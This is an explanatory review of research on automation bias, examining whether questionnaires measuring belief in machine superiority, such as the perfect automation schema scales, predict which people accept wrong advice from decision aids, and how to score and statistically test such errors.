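# Do beliefs in machine superiority predict who makes automation-bias errors?

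## What the beliefs are and which errors they are supposed to predict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking and checking for oneself. Psychologists first described it in aviation and have since studied it in medicine, hiring and the everyday use of chatbots. One explanation is that some people believe machines are more accurate, objective and reliable than humans at the task. Several questionnaires measure how strongly a person believes this, but measuring the belief does not establish whether it predicts who makes automation-bias errors.

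Radiologists made the first kind of error in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. The study gave 27 of them 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that on those 12 the share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic, because no working product is wrong on 12 cases in 40 and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. They do show that trained people will accept a wrong suggestion about an image they are looking at.

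The second kind of error occurs when an alarm fails to sound and the operator misses the problem. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each ran a simulated flight with a tracking task, a map and four gauges. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenter told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map could not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

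### Errors, trust and reliance

A decision aid is any system, from an alarm to a chatbot, that gives a person advice, warnings or answers for a judgement the person still makes. A commission error is following the aid's advice when it is wrong, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. People miss problems without an aid too, so not every miss is an omission error. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 39% with the system and 71% without it. Because they missed more than a quarter of these cancers even without the system, only the additional misses count against it.

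*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of using or following the aid, whether or not the aid is right. In this account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow, so trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

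People can rely on an aid without making errors. Skitka's students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.68. Relying on that aid was reasonable overall, but it led to errors on the events where the aid was wrong. A questionnaire could therefore predict how much trust people report, or how often they follow an aid in general, without predicting who follows it when it is wrong. Evidence about one of these three outcomes does not necessarily apply to the others.

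A lasting disposition to trust machines is different from an attitude to one particular aid. A person may already be inclined to trust machines when they start using a new system, then revise their view of that system after an hour. Merritt and Ilgen, in *Not all trust is created equal* (2008), called these dispositional and history-based trust. Similarly, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), distinguish trust from a tendency to monitor machines poorly across many situations. Screening people before they use an aid requires a measure of disposition, because they have not yet formed an attitude to that aid.

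### The hypothesis and its complications

The hypothesis is that people who think machines are superior see less reason to check them, so they check less and make more errors of both kinds.

The hypothesis that belief in machine superiority predicts these errors comes from the original account of automation bias. Mosier and Skitka (1996) defined the bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) sets out the three explanations that Mosier and Skitka offered. People may be cognitive misers, who take whatever answer saves them thought. They may regard the computer as an authority, more reliable than they are. Or they may feel that the machine shares responsibility for the task, and so make less effort, as people do in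 group projects. Only the authority explanation requires a belief in machine superiority, because people who think poorly of computers can still avoid mental effort or feel less responsible.

The authority explanation has some support. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid had made them more accurate also made more omission and more commission errors. But they were asked about that particular aid after the task, so their answers may reflect how they had used it and cannot be treated as a measure of a disposition they already had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions. So were participants for whom a correction took extra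 effort, as the cognitive-miser explanation predicts.

Other findings fit the hypothesis less well. One experiment in Sánchez's review gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. If bad advice does as much harm when it comes from a colleague, beliefs about machines cannot fully explain the harm. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to use a human aid's answers as a shortcut too. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both errors occur in novices and experts alike and result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the machine, with attention playing a central role, which would make belief one influence among many.

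Believing in a machine's superiority also involves a comparison, and a person can rate a machine highly but rate themselves higher. Dzindolet and colleagues had students search 200 briefly shown photographs for a camouflaged soldier. Before starting, the students estimated that an automated aid would make 14.19 mistakes on average and a human helper 46.17, although the instructions warned that the aid was not perfect. The researchers call this expectation a "bias toward automation" and distinguish it from automation bias, which concerns what people do with the output.

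Students in these experiments did not behave as expected. They recorded their own answers before seeing the aid's, then chose whether their reward would depend on their answers or the aid's. Of the students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues infer that people rely on an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A scale with questions only about machines does not measure people's trust in themselves.

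#### Before and after a visible failure

Dzindolet and colleagues later proposed that people hold a "perfect automation schema", a preexisting belief that automation performs almost without fault. They proposed it to explain why students said they thought better of automated aids than of human ones, yet were more likely to ignore the automated aids.

The schema explains this by how people interpret mistakes. Everyone expects a human adviser to make occasional mistakes, so one mistake changes little. When people expect a machine to be perfect, an error contradicts that expectation, so they remember it and take it as a sign that the machine is broken. Trust should then fall steeply, especially among the people who expected the most.

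So the same belief predicts opposite errors at different times. Before the aid visibly fails, strong believers should check it too little and accept wrong advice. Afterward, they should rely on it too little, which helps them avoid its errors but also leads them to reject correct answers. In a hypothetical session, an aid gives 12 wrong suggestions, and everyone learns after the sixth that it can be wrong. Strong believers accept five of the first six and one of the last six, while everyone else accepts three from each half. Both groups make six errors, so a researcher who counts errors over the whole session finds no relation between belief and error, even though belief affected errors in both halves.

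Much then depends on whether people notice the failure. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) reports three further soldier-detection studies, in which students began by considering the aid trustworthy and reliable. According to the schema account, that view would not change until they noticed an error, and many errors go unnoticed. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports a hiring experiment with 260 people, some of whom received applicant scores from a biased algorithm. About 60% of that group did not notice the bias, even when asked about it directly. As a whole, the group did change more of the algorithm's scores than people with an unbiased one, so some of them may have reacted to faults they could not name. Omission errors are even harder to learn from, because when the aid fails to give a warning, people have nothing to check. If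 the schema account is right, belief should predict errors best where people are least likely to notice the aid's failures.

### The questionnaires

Three families of scale try to capture the belief.

- The perfect automation schema scales began with Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. One subscale, high expectations, asks how well automated systems perform. The other, all-or-none thinking, asks whether a system either works perfectly or is broken.
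- Propensity-to-trust scales measure a stable general tendency to trust machines before knowing a particular one. They need not mention perfection at all.
- Machine-heuristic scales measure the shortcut "a machine produced this, so it is accurate, objective or unbiased". Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach point out the risk in it: people who expect an algorithm to be less biased than a human may overlook the bias it has.

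Complacency-potential scales are related, but they measure how ready a person is to leave automation unmonitored, which is closer to a habit than to a belief that machines are superior. Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, is the obvious rival predictor because it fits the cognitive-miser explanation and involves no view of machines.

### How to read the statistics

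A correlation measures how closely two scores move together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. In Skitka's experiment, the belief that the aid improved accuracy correlated .44 with omission errors and .59 with commission errors. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with the other, about 19% and 35%. The correlations are large for a psychological measure, but they come from 39 students. With so few people, a standard 95% interval around the .44 runs from roughly .14 to .66, so the relation could be weak or strong.

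When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone accepts a wrong suggestion, researchers often report an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 40% chance means odds of 0.67. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio "per standard deviation" compares people whose scores on the scale are one standard deviation apart. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If an imaginary scale had an odds ratio of 1.5 per standard deviation, and a person with an average score accepted wrong advice 40% of the time, someone one standard deviation higher would have odds of 0.67 × 1.5 = 1, a 50% chance. Someone one standard deviation lower would have about a 31% chance. The groups would really differ, but a score would be a poor basis for judging whether any one person will accept wrong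 advice.

Cronbach's alpha indicates how consistently the items of a scale hang together. For items with equal spread it depends on just two things, the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r*:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Skitka's two questions about accuracy had an alpha of .95, which requires a correlation of about .90 between them. Her four questions about how hard the task felt had an alpha of .85 with an average correlation of only about .59, because adding items raises alpha even when they are less closely correlated. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least .70. When alpha is low, random noise in the scores weakens their correlation with other measures. If the true correlation between a belief and errors were .40, a scale with an alpha of .60 would show a correlation of about .31, even if the errors were counted perfectly. A high alpha, however, may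 mean only that the questions are redundant.

Factor fit is how well people's answers to a scale match the structure its designers intended. If a scale is meant to measure two things, its items should fall into two clusters, and factor analysis checks whether the correlations among the items match that plan. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be close to 1, with .95 a common target, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be close to 0, with .06 or .08 a common ceiling. Poor fit may mean that a total score mixes different beliefs, which matters a lot for a schema whose two halves could push behaviour in opposite directions. Good fit concerns only how people answer the items, so testing whether the scale predicts errors still requires observing those people as they use an aid that is wrong.

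## How to score a person's errors and test whether a belief predicts them

Testing whether belief in machine superiority predicts errors requires a belief score and an error score for each person. Researchers can get the belief score from a published questionnaire, but they have to construct the error score themselves from a series of cases, or trials, in which the decision aid's advice is sometimes wrong. Several common ways of constructing it cannot show whether the belief predicts errors. To measure commission errors, researchers need trials with wrong advice, while omission errors require monitoring tasks in which the aid fails to give a warning.

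### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

The simplest score is the share of trials on which a person's final answer matches the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, eight of which used this score. The score measures general reliance but reveals little about errors. Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 trials and a person's answers match its advice on 80. That person may have followed all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice, or followed all 20 pieces of wrong advice and only 60 pieces of right advice. Accuracy, which 16 of the studies reported, has a similar weakness, because anyone who follows all of a good aid's advice will be accurate.

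Wrong-advice trials therefore need their own score. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, define over-reliance as the chance that a person's decision matches the AI's prediction when the prediction is wrong, and under-reliance as the chance that the decision differs from the prediction when the prediction is right. Researchers should report both, because a belief that raises over-reliance may lower under-reliance by just as much.

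Even on wrong-advice trials, a matching answer does not prove that the person followed the aid. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that agreement scores cannot separate reliance from cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. On a yes-or-no question the problem is severe, since anyone who gets the answer wrong alone automatically matches the wrong advice. The remedy is to record the person's own answer, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review did this. On a wrong-advice trial there are then four possible outcomes:

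| Own answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The person gave up a correct answer to follow wrong advice |
| Right | Right | The person kept a correct answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | The person made the mistake before seeing the advice |
| Wrong | Right | The person corrected the mistake despite the advice |

Only the top row is a clear commission error. Suppose two people each face ten trials with wrong advice. The first gets six right alone but gives up three of those answers after seeing the advice. The second, who knows the subject better, gets nine right alone and also gives up three. If neither corrects any mistakes, their final answers match the wrong advice seven times and four times. Most of that gap comes from their difference in knowledge rather than in susceptibility to the aid. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) accounts for this with a score called relative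 self-reliance, which divides the number of correct first answers a person keeps against wrong advice by the number of correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice. The two people score 50% and 67%.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) scored more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets this way, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 80% of the time, so they made a commission error about one time in five. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. A score based on final agreement with the AI would not have shown how often people kept their own answer.

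Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice may make them more committed to that answer than they would be at work, where many aids show their output straight away. A researcher who wants a more realistic test can show the advice from the start and have a separate group judge the same cases alone. If 56% of the advised group and 40% of the unadvised group give the wrong answer, the aid accounts for about 16 percentage points. But this comparison doesn't show which people the aid misled, and the researcher needs to know that to test whether a belief predicts errors.

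People's errors are harder to score this way when they use chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a person may accept one part of a reply and reject another, or change the question over several turns, so there is no single moment of acceptance. Many requests also have no correct answer. A researcher can still plant errors in replies to factual questions and record whether people check those replies, but the results may not apply to someone using a chatbot to draft a report or think through a career decision.

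### Separating a tendency to follow from the ability to tell

People can make many commission errors because they follow nearly all advice, or because they cannot tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard method in research on perception, measures these separately. The right advice is the signal. Following it is a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. If *H* is the share of right advice a person follows and *F* the share of wrong advice, then

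$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 when a person follows right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The criterion, *c*, is negative when the person leans towards following advice and positive when they lean towards rejecting it.

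*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why the distinction matters. In it, 240 people each judged whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that was right on 12 listings and wrong on four. One group saw only the model's overall advice. Another also saw its assessments based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, each with an explanation. The table gives the published rates for those two groups and the signal-detection values calculated from them.

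| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice (*H*) | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Followed wrong advice (*F*) | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

For the group with only the overall advice, *z*(0.678) is 0.462 and *z*(0.562) is 0.156. Their difference gives a *d′* of 0.31, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a *c* of −0.31. The fuller display barely improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, but people who saw it had a clearly stronger tendency to follow advice.

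People with the fuller display made more correct decisions because they followed more of the advice, which was right three times out of four. Their higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that they were better judges. Someone who followed every recommendation without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, beating both groups. Had the advice been right only half the time, the same rates of following would have produced 55.8% and 56.4% correct. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy and agreement scores can conceal a shift in how much evidence people require before they accept an answer.

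These values describe groups, and the evidence for the shift is stronger on trials with right advice than on trials with wrong advice. Across all four versions of the display, Mishra and colleagues found a clear difference in how often people followed right advice (p = .0008) but not wrong advice (p = .218), for which they had a third as many trials.

The advice was also on screen from the start, so *d′* partly measures knowledge of car prices. A person who ignored the advice and judged 60% of the cars correctly would match right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time, giving a *d′* of 0.51 and a *c* of 0. Berger and colleagues count only trials on which the person's first answer disagreed with the AI. The rates of 34% and 20% from their datasets give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63, a lean against the advice. Part of the difference from the car experiment comes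 from leaving out trials on which people already agreed with the AI, so it is only safe to compare criteria from studies that count the same trials.

Belief in machine superiority could predict errors in two ways. If strong believers check less, they should be worse at telling good advice from bad, and a higher belief score should go with a lower *d′*. If they check as much as others but accept the advice when unsure, a higher score should go with a lower *c*. They would then make more commission errors but also accept more correct advice, so with a good aid they might be more accurate overall. A regression across all trials can test both possibilities, with following the advice as the outcome and the belief score, whether the advice is wrong, and their interaction as predictors. If the belief score predicts following but there is no interaction, strong believers are more likely to follow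 advice in general, and make more errors only because some of it is wrong.

### Measuring the belief before the task

The students in Skitka's study rated the aid only after using it, so their ratings could correlate with their errors even if beliefs had no effect. Suppose 100 people start with the same high opinion of machines. Forty happen to notice the aid making mistakes, so they start overriding it and think less of it. The other 60 notice nothing, accept the wrong advice and keep their high opinion. On a questionnaire at the end, higher opinions of machines would go with more errors, but both differences would come from whether people noticed the aid's mistakes.

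The opposite distortion can occur if the researcher reveals the correct answers before the questionnaire. The people who accepted the most wrong advice then have the most reason to rate the aid lower, so a belief that contributed to their errors may seem unrelated to those errors or even protective.

The timing of a question can change how its answers relate to reliance on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to judge the same images without an AI system and later with one, and to rate their confidence on the same scale after each judgement. Experts who were more confident when working alone moved slightly less towards the AI's estimates, a result on the edge of statistical significance (p = .050). But higher confidence in the round with the AI went with more movement towards its estimates (p < .001). One likely reason is that agreeing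 with the AI made the experts feel surer, in which case their later confidence was a result of relying on it.

Mishra and colleagues sensibly measured people's general propensity to trust automated systems before the task and their trust in the particular system after it. But answering a page of questions about whether machines make mistakes may make people warier during the task. Collecting the belief scores in a separate session some days earlier reduces that risk.

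### Allowing for noise

Error counts contain random noise just as questionnaires do, and it weakens the correlation further. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the standard formula for the correlation a study should expect to observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{belief}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{errors}}}$$

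Suppose the true correlation between belief and commission errors is 0.20, and reliability is 0.65 for the questionnaire and 0.40 for the error score. The expected observed correlation is then 0.20 × √(0.65 × 0.40), or about 0.10.

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people a study needs. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With the usual 5% significance level, the required number is approximately

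$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

where arctanh is a function that barely changes small correlations. A correlation of 0.20 requires about 194 people, and one of 0.10 requires about 750. If a researcher plans for 0.20 and recruits 194 people, but noise cuts the correlation to 0.10, the study has only about a 29% chance of detecting it. A null result from such a study is weak evidence that the belief does not matter.

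The error score is usually the noisier of the two, because most experiments include few wrong-advice trials. The car experiment had four, so only five scores were possible, and two people with the same tendency to err could score at opposite ends of the scale by chance. Someone whose true rate of accepting wrong advice is 60%, for example, has an 18% chance of accepting at most one of the four and a 13% chance of accepting all of them.

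More trials average out this luck. The table below assumes that people accept wrong advice 60% of the time on average, that their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that all trials are equally difficult. As before, the true correlation is 0.20 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.65.

| Wrong-advice trials per person | Reliability of the error score | Expected correlation | People needed for 80% power |
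|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.09 | about 1,030 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.11 | about 660 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.13 | about 480 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.14 | about 370 |

Signal-detection scores for individuals are even less reliable with so few trials. If a person follows all four pieces of wrong advice, *F* is 100% and *z*(*F*) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a response to the count and one to the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it to score how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, a person who follows ten of 12 pieces of right advice and all four pieces of wrong advice gets a *d′* of −0.41. If they reject one of the four, their *d′* is 0.35. That one answer changes the score by about ten times the difference between the two groups in the car experiment.

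A bias that is easy to demonstrate in a group can still be a poor way of ranking people. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes this problem in tests of attention and self-control. In the Stroop task, nearly everyone is slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Because the effect is similar in size across people, small samples are enough to detect it, but the differences between people are small compared with the noise. Automation bias may behave in the same way. Wrong suggestions affected Dratsch's radiologists, for instance, but this does not establish that some of them were consistently more susceptible than others.

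In the car experiment, overall accuracy did not distinguish people. Their scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, and luck alone over 16 trials would produce about 12 if everyone had the same ability. The statistical model likewise estimated almost no variation between people. Propensity to trust did not predict correct decisions (odds ratio 1.05 per standard deviation, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.14), but there was hardly any variation for it to predict. Accuracy was also the wrong outcome for testing the hypothesis, because a trusting person who followed more advice would have gained on the 12 trials with correct advice and lost on the four with wrong advice, and accuracy combines the two.

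Self-rated knowledge of car prices had no detectable relation to overall accuracy (p = .766), but people who rated their knowledge higher were more likely to override the AI when its advice was wrong (p = .025). This is one result among many and may not hold up, but it suggests that a researcher who looks only at total accuracy can miss a predictor of commission errors.

Comparing the average errors of strong and weak believers does not avoid the problem. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that poor reliability shrinks differences between groups as well as correlations. Krajcsi recommends adding trials and recruiting a more varied sample, because people who differ more are easier to tell apart. University students, for instance, tend to be more alike than other people of the same age. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict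 tasks*, Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023) obtained reliable individual scores from redesigned attention tests in just under 100 trials per task, which they considered an improvement on the standard versions.

However, adding wrong-advice trials lengthens the session. With an aid that is right 75% of the time, 16 wrong-advice trials require 64 trials in all, four times as many as each person completed in the car experiment. Making the aid wrong more often shortens the session but gives people more chances to notice its errors, and the perfect automation schema predicts that strong believers will change their behaviour once they do. Researchers should therefore score trials before and after the first noticed failure separately, although this leaves fewer trials for each score. With any design, they can check how noisy the scores are by scoring the odd-numbered and even-numbered wrong-advice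 trials separately and correlating the two scores. If the correlation is weak, no questionnaire is likely to predict the scores well.

### Testing whether the belief adds anything

A belief score may correlate with errors because both are related to a third factor, such as skill. People who know little about a task may make more errors and also think more highly of machines that can do it. To account for this, researchers can test incremental validity, which is whether the belief score improves a prediction of errors that already includes skill.

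Suppose that commission errors correlate 0.20 with belief and −0.40 with skill, and that belief and skill correlate −0.30. Belief alone then accounts for 4% of the variation in errors, skill alone for 16%, and the two together for 16.7%. Belief adds less than one percentage point, so an employer who already has a test of skill would gain little from the belief questionnaire. A poor measure of skill would make belief look more useful than it is, because belief would also correlate with the differences in skill that the measure missed.

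Berger and colleagues divided people in five datasets into three groups by their accuracy without AI. This accuracy strongly predicted how accurate the same people were with AI advice, but the groups did not differ systematically in sensitivity or in their lean towards the advice. Skilled people seem to have done better mainly because they had more correct answers to begin with. Controlling for skill therefore matters most when a study scores only final answers.

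Besides skill, need for cognition could also explain the errors, so it belongs in the same model. Shaw and Nave's experiments measured it alongside trust in AI. Experience and confidence are other possible explanations, and the pathology experiment included both.

#### Isolating the error in the pathology experiment

In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first worked alone, then estimated the same images with an AI's prediction on screen. The two rounds were at least two weeks apart, which was intended to let the experts forget their answers. The AI was a working system, so the wrong advice came from its own errors and the researchers did not have to invent any. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

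The researchers scored a percentage estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true value. Direct DNA sequencing needs that share of tumour cells. They counted automation bias only when the expert had been correct without the AI, the AI was wrong, and the expert's estimate with the AI was also wrong.

In 67 of 560 judgements made with the AI, experts crossed the threshold to agree with it. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The reported automation-bias rate of about 7% is the 38 divided by all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong. The share of correct judgements that experts gave up when the AI contradicted them must be higher, and is better for comparing people or studies.

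The threshold also affects which changes count. An expert who moves from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI prediction of 40% crosses it, but one who moves from 5% to 20% after seeing 35% does not, although both moved halfway to the AI's prediction. There were 19 harmful changes both with and without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth with time pressure and 19.4 without it.

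Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is imprecise, and an expert who says 24% one month may say 27% the next. Because nobody judged the images alone a second time, the experiment cannot separate this inconsistency from the AI's influence. A control group that worked alone in both rounds would show how often experts cross the threshold without advice.

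The 38 harmful changes come to about 1.4 per expert, far too few to score individuals. To analyse personal traits, the researchers instead measured how far each estimate moved towards the AI's, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting its figure. The average was 0.51. Each step up a four-level scale of professional experience was associated with a score 0.06 lower, after allowing for confidence. This measure uses nearly every judgement, which greatly reduces the noise, but an expert who moves towards a correct prediction gets the same score as one who moves towards a wrong one. The result therefore shows that experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but not whether they made fewer commission errors.

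## The perfect automation schema scales: what they measure and what they predict

Dzindolet and colleagues first proposed the perfect automation schema to explain why students ignored automated aids that they had rated highly. Carretta, Cucinelli and colleagues mention in *Expectations of bank automation* (2024) that when students in that research explained what they had done with the aid, they pointed to specific errors they believed it had made. A belief that machines should never make mistakes would account for both findings.

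This explanation was plausible but partly circular, because the main evidence for the belief was the behaviour it was supposed to cause. It also described students in general and gave no way of telling who held the belief more strongly. Nobody could compare people with stronger and weaker schemas until 2015, because there was no measure of the schema. Merritt and colleagues write in their 2019 paper on complacency that the schema's originators observed larger falls in trust among people with stronger schemas, but the originators had only hypothesised this.

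### The seven questions

The scale in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* has seven items. Four measure high expectations. One of these is "Automated systems rarely make mistakes," and the other three make the stronger claims that automated systems perform perfectly, that people can always count on them to decide accurately, and that nobody has reason to question their decisions. The remaining three items measure all-or-none thinking. They state that "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken," that a system that makes a mistake is useless, and that only faulty systems give imperfect results. People rate how much they agree with each item, usually on a five-point scale.

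Only the first subscale measures anything like a belief in machine superiority, and even its items compare machines with perfection and never mention humans. The all-or-none items are about what an error implies about a machine, so someone who thinks most machines are badly made could agree with all three.

Unlike the rest of its subscale, the item about having no reason to question a system's decisions comes close to measuring whether people think they should check the system. If high expectations turned out to predict commission errors, a researcher would want to test whether the relation held without that item. Otherwise the result might show only that people who see no need to check machines tend not to check them.

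### Trust level and loss of trust

In the two studies behind the 2015 scale, people completed the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported how much they trusted them. People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking tended to lose more trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations were not associated with larger losses. The two subscales also correlated only weakly. The researchers concluded that the subscales might measure two separate beliefs, and that all-or-none thinking was the better measure of the schema. They considered high expectations closer to a general propensity to trust machines.

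Three later studies, published together, found the opposite pattern. Two used a simulator in which people interacted with a robot, and the third surveyed F-16 pilots about an automatic system that prevents their aircraft from hitting the ground. In all three, people with higher expectations reported more trust, and all-or-none thinking was not clearly related to trust.

These results conflict only if trust and loss of trust are the same outcome. The invented figures below show how both results could be right. They assume that high expectations add 20 points to a person's initial trust, and that all-or-none thinking adds 20 points to the drop in trust after an error.

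| Person | Trust before an error | Trust after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither belief | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| High expectations only | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| All-or-none thinking only | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Both beliefs | 80 | 50 | 30 |

Only high expectations predict trust measured before any error, and only all-or-none thinking predicts how much trust drops after one. The pilots may not have had a failure in mind when they rated their system, in which case all-or-none thinking would not have affected their ratings.

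The same reasoning also implies that if people rate their trust after an error, the two beliefs should affect that trust in opposite directions. A person who holds both beliefs, and so best fits the original idea of the schema, would end up with the same trust as a person who holds neither.

The other evidence supports the first half of this account better than the second. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed 316 people a two-minute video of a security robot confronting three actors and using a non-lethal weapon on one of them. Each subscale was related to trust in the robot after controlling for the other, but only high expectations were related to wanting such robots in use. All-or-none thinking can therefore be related to how much trust people report as well as how much they lose, so the subscales are less clearly divided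 than the table suggests.

Two experiments tracked trust as it changed. In the larger one, Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, gave 130 people, with an average age of 22.6, the 2015 scale among many other questionnaires. The participants then searched for threats at 100 sites with help from an automated detector, which was right on 62% to 70% of them. After each site, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it. The researchers fitted each person's ratings with a model in which expected trust after a run of successes and failures is

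$$\text{expected trust} = \frac{G}{G + B}, \qquad G = g + s\,u, \qquad B = b + f\,v$$

Here *G* is the person's total good experience of automation, and *B* is their total bad experience. They start at *g* and *b*, the good and bad experience the person brings to the task. Each of the detector's *s* successes then adds *u* to *G*, and each of its *f* failures adds *v* to *B*.

The researchers then sorted people by their average trust and by how well the model fitted them. The 91 "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that changed as the model predicted. The 25 "disbelievers" had consistently low trust, and the 14 "oscillators" had trust that swung unpredictably.

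The disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups, averaging 1.55 out of 5 against 1.88 for the Bayesian decision makers and 2.14 for the oscillators. Their initial trust, calculated from the model's average fitted values, was also lower, at about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with 0.64 for the Bayesian decision makers. Expectations therefore differed between people whose trust differed from the start, as the simulator and pilot studies would suggest.

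All-or-none thinking did not clearly separate the groups. If such thinking makes trust collapse after errors, the oscillators might have been expected to score high on it, but they averaged 1.79 and the Bayesian decision makers 1.80. This test is weak because there were only 14 oscillators and their trust could swing for reasons other than the detector's errors. The disbelievers, who gave failures far more weight than successes, scored slightly higher, at 2.00. They differed from the Bayesian decision makers by about 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.74, which is consistent with a moderate effect or none.

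*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), the smaller experiment, reported the same three groups. Forty-five people searched 100 simulated houses while a drone advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Disbelievers again had lower expectations than the other two groups, and the groups again showed no clear difference in all-or-none thinking. The repetition matters because Chung and Yang tested 28 characteristics, and about one of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. However, Yang worked on both experiments, so a replication by another laboratory would be stronger evidence.

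High expectations are consistently related to how much people trust an aid. The evidence linking all-or-none thinking to loss of trust comes mainly from the two studies in the original paper.

### Reliability and the updated scale

Both subscales are short, which limits their reliability. In a study of 475 people, Merritt's group found alphas of only 0.69 and 0.64, and the factor model fit poorly. Carretta and colleagues found higher alphas, 0.84 for high expectations and 0.70 for all-or-none thinking, when they gave an Italian translation to 572 people in a survey about banking.

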